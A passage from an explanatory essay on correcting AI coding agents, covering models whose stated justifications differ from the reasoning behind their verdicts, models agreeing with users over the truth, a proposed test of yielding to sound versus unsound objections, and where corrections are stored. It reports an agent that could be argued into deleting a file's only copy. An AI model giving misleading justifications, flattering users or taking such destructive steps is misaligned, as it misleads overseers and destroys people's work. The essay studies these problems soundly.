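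Another of their results makes it harder to correct a model by arguing with it. On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model they could check used one kind of argument in its reasoning and another in the justification it presented. Refuting the justification might therefore not address the argument that led to the verdict.

The evidence on why models give way is mixed. Henselmans and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers had models debate each other and assigned one a false answer. That model tended to concede, so whether a model concedes may depend partly on the truth. But they also cite research in which models agreed with users instead of telling them the truth.

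Researchers could design a better test using the scoring method that Kuhl and colleagues used with babies. They would raise sound objections to some of a coding agent's decisions and unsound objections to others, in the same tone and at the same length. The agent's score would be the average of how often it gave way to sound objections and how often it held firm against unsound ones. An agent that gave way to 80% of the sound objections and 75% of the unsound ones would score 52.5%, while one that always gave way would score 50%. If the first agent gave way to only 15% of the unsound objections, it would score 82.5%.

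An agent with a low score would be dangerous because a developer who wrongly insisted that a file was backed up could persuade it to delete the only copy. Further feedback might make the problem worse. If raters like agents that back down, training on their ratings will reward backing down, and the corrections will mainly teach the agent that people like being agreed with.

### How long a correction lasts

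Even a sound correction usually has no lasting effect on a language model, because only training changes the weights and companies have good reasons to keep them fixed during use. The same weights usually serve many people, so a change made after one developer's complaint would alter the model for everyone. Malicious users could also teach it harmful habits, and the company would have to keep retesting it. Developers have three main ways to preserve a correction.

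| Where the correction is kept | How long it lasts | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | Until the session ends or the text no longer fits in what the model can read | That session |
| In a note for later sessions | As long as the software keeps loading the note | Sessions that load the note |
| In the weights, through further training | Until later training changes them again | Every copy that uses the new weights |

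A note can distort the correction it records. If the agent writes "Always ask before deleting files", it will keep asking the developer about temporary files that nobody wants. If it writes that she was upset about one file, it will protect only that file. It would do better to record the reason for the correction, which was that nobody had confirmed that another copy existed. But an agent that starts a new session with this note still learns about the deletion by reading, as it would from advice somebody else had left.

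Further training can make the agent behave differently without a reminder, but it also changes copies that never worked for this developer, and it may leave them with no record of the deletion. By contrast, a child who has to apologise for breaking a window usually remembers both breaking it and the lesson.

Deechee's separate vocabularies suggest a compromise. What one tutor taught the robot lasted from session to session without affecting what it said to the others. A company could do something similar for a coding agent by training a small set of extra weights for each team that used it. The agent could then explain itself to the team, hear why its excuse was inadequate, and change in a way that lasted, which McGeer thinks is how children become responsible. But if it couldn't tell a sound objection from an unsound one, it would also retain the team's mistakes.
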